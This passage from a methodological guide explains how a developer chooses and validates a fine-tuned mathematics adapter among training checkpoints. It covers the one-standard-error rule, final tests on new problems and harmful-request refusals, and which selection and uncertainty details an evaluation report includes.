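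Using one standard error is only a convention. *Honesty in Causal Forests* notes that a one-sided significance test at the 5% level would use a threshold of about 1.6 standard errors. In the running example, that would lower the cut-off to 67.9% and again select Run 1, so the developer should choose the multiple before seeing the scores.

*Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) justifies the rule by noting that a poor candidate in a large set can easily do well by chance. It uses a variant that picks the candidate with the lowest upper limit on its error, which avoids deciding which candidate is simplest. Here the variant would just pick the top score again, because all the checkpoints answer the same 500 problems and their scores have nearly the same standard error.

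The rule also needs a reason to prefer one direction. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) uses the simpler of two models that score within one standard error of each other, but drops the rule when tuning a setting where there is no prior reason to favour high or low values. For adapters, there is some reason to favour a smaller change, since Huang and colleagues' finished adapters had gone past the best trade-off between mathematics and general ability. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that early checkpoints are not always safer, so the developer should measure the change in the model's answers instead of counting training steps, and still run every safety check.

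Choosing Run 4 over Run 2 lowers expected accuracy only slightly. Run 4 scored 0.8 points lower. If about half of such a gap is real, as in the earlier pool with no benchmark-specific differences, the expected loss is about 0.4 points. If only a quarter of the gap reflects the intended behaviour, the expected loss is about 0.2 points.

### The decision in the running example

The developer freezes Run 4's last checkpoint and four requirements, then runs each check once on new items. A teacher writes 500 problems for the same syllabus and reads 100 solutions from the base model and 100 from the adapter.

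| Final check | Requirement | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 new problems | At least 4 points above base | 66.4% against 60.4%: +6.0 (2.3 to 9.7) |
| Related benchmark, 500 problems | At least 2 points above base | 58.0% against 55.0%: +3.0 (−0.5 to 6.5) |
| Valid working in 100 solutions | At least as many as base | 58 against 52: +6 (−3 to 15) |
| 200 new harmful requests | At least 186 refused | 189 refused: 94.5% (90% to 97%) |

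The adapter passes all four, so under the plan the developer deploys it. The gain on new problems is clearly above zero, but the gains on the related benchmark and in valid working could be due to chance. The developer should therefore describe the adapter as better at problems from this syllabus, not at mathematics generally. The true refusal rate could be as low as 90%. If that would be unacceptable in a product for schools, the developer should have used more requests or a stricter limit, and should retest that way on new requests before release.

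If the adapter had refused only 180 requests, the plan would have required the developer to keep the base model. Run 1's checkpoint refused slightly more requests in the early test, but the developer had not named it as a reserve, so using it instead would have required testing it under a new plan with new final items.

Keeping the last checkpoint is a reasonable default when the validation set is very small or the candidates all come from one planned run. Chang and colleagues found no rule that clearly beat it overall, and using it by default leaves only one candidate, so its score needs no correction for lucky selection. The last checkpoint still has to pass the final checks.

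Using no adapter can be the right decision even when nothing fails badly. Suppose a few solved examples in the prompt had raised the base model's benchmark score from 62% to 69%. Run 4 would then lead by only 0.2 points, far too little to justify the work of maintaining an adapter and the possible loss of refusals. The same applies if the gain disappears when the developer removes duplicates from the training data.

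### What to report

A report that gives only "69.2%, up from 62.0%" would be accurate, but readers could not tell how strongly the benchmark had shaped the result. They need at least five more pieces of information.

| Item | In the running example | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 20 checkpoints from four runs, with no discarded runs | How much of the lead could be luck |
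| Selection rule | Within 1.3 points of the top score, then lowest KL, fixed before scoring | Whether the developer chose the rule to suit a favourite |
| Test uses | Benchmark: 20 checkpoints in one round. New problems: one adapter, once | Whether scores guided later training |
| Baselines | Base model 62%, with solved examples 64%, best of 20 without known duplicates 66% | How much could come from formatting or leakage |
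| Failed checks | Run 2 refused only 91% of harmful requests in early tests | Which problems the training recipe can cause |

The count of candidates should include abandoned runs and settings, because a developer who tries 200 checkpoints and reports only the last 20 hides most of the selection. NAAIMES similarly asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final ones. The description of test uses should also state whether the developer saw only the scores or also read the failed items.

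Each result needs a measure of uncertainty and an explanation of what that measure covers. According to the author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should name the source of the variation, such as random initialisation or the choice of test items, and say whether they are reporting a standard deviation or a standard error. If three training runs have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the standard error of their average is 0.75 points, so "± 1.3" without an explanation could mislead.

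*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's items but not on the wider population. In the running example, the usual interval of about 4 points either side of a 70% score reflects uncertainty about accuracy on similar problems that the developer didn't test. If the model always picks the most probable next token, its accuracy on the 500 tested problems is almost certain, although NAAIMES notes that the way providers process requests can still make outputs vary slightly.

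*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes statistical methods for measuring the precision of language model results and comparing two models. An adapter and its base model answer the same items, so the report should give a confidence interval for the gain itself. On the 500 new problems, the standard error of the gain is 1.9 points, whereas treating the two scores as independent would give 3.0.

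Few published results contain this much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. An independent measurement of an adapter would therefore be valuable too, but it would not show how many candidates the developer had discarded.

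*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a draft of a voluntary standard for NIST. It lists evaluation results as a recommended field and measures of their reliability, such as confidence intervals, as an optional one. The default model profile has no field for the number of candidates or the rule for choosing between them, so a developer could follow it completely and leave out both. The developer could report them in extra fields, which the draft allows.
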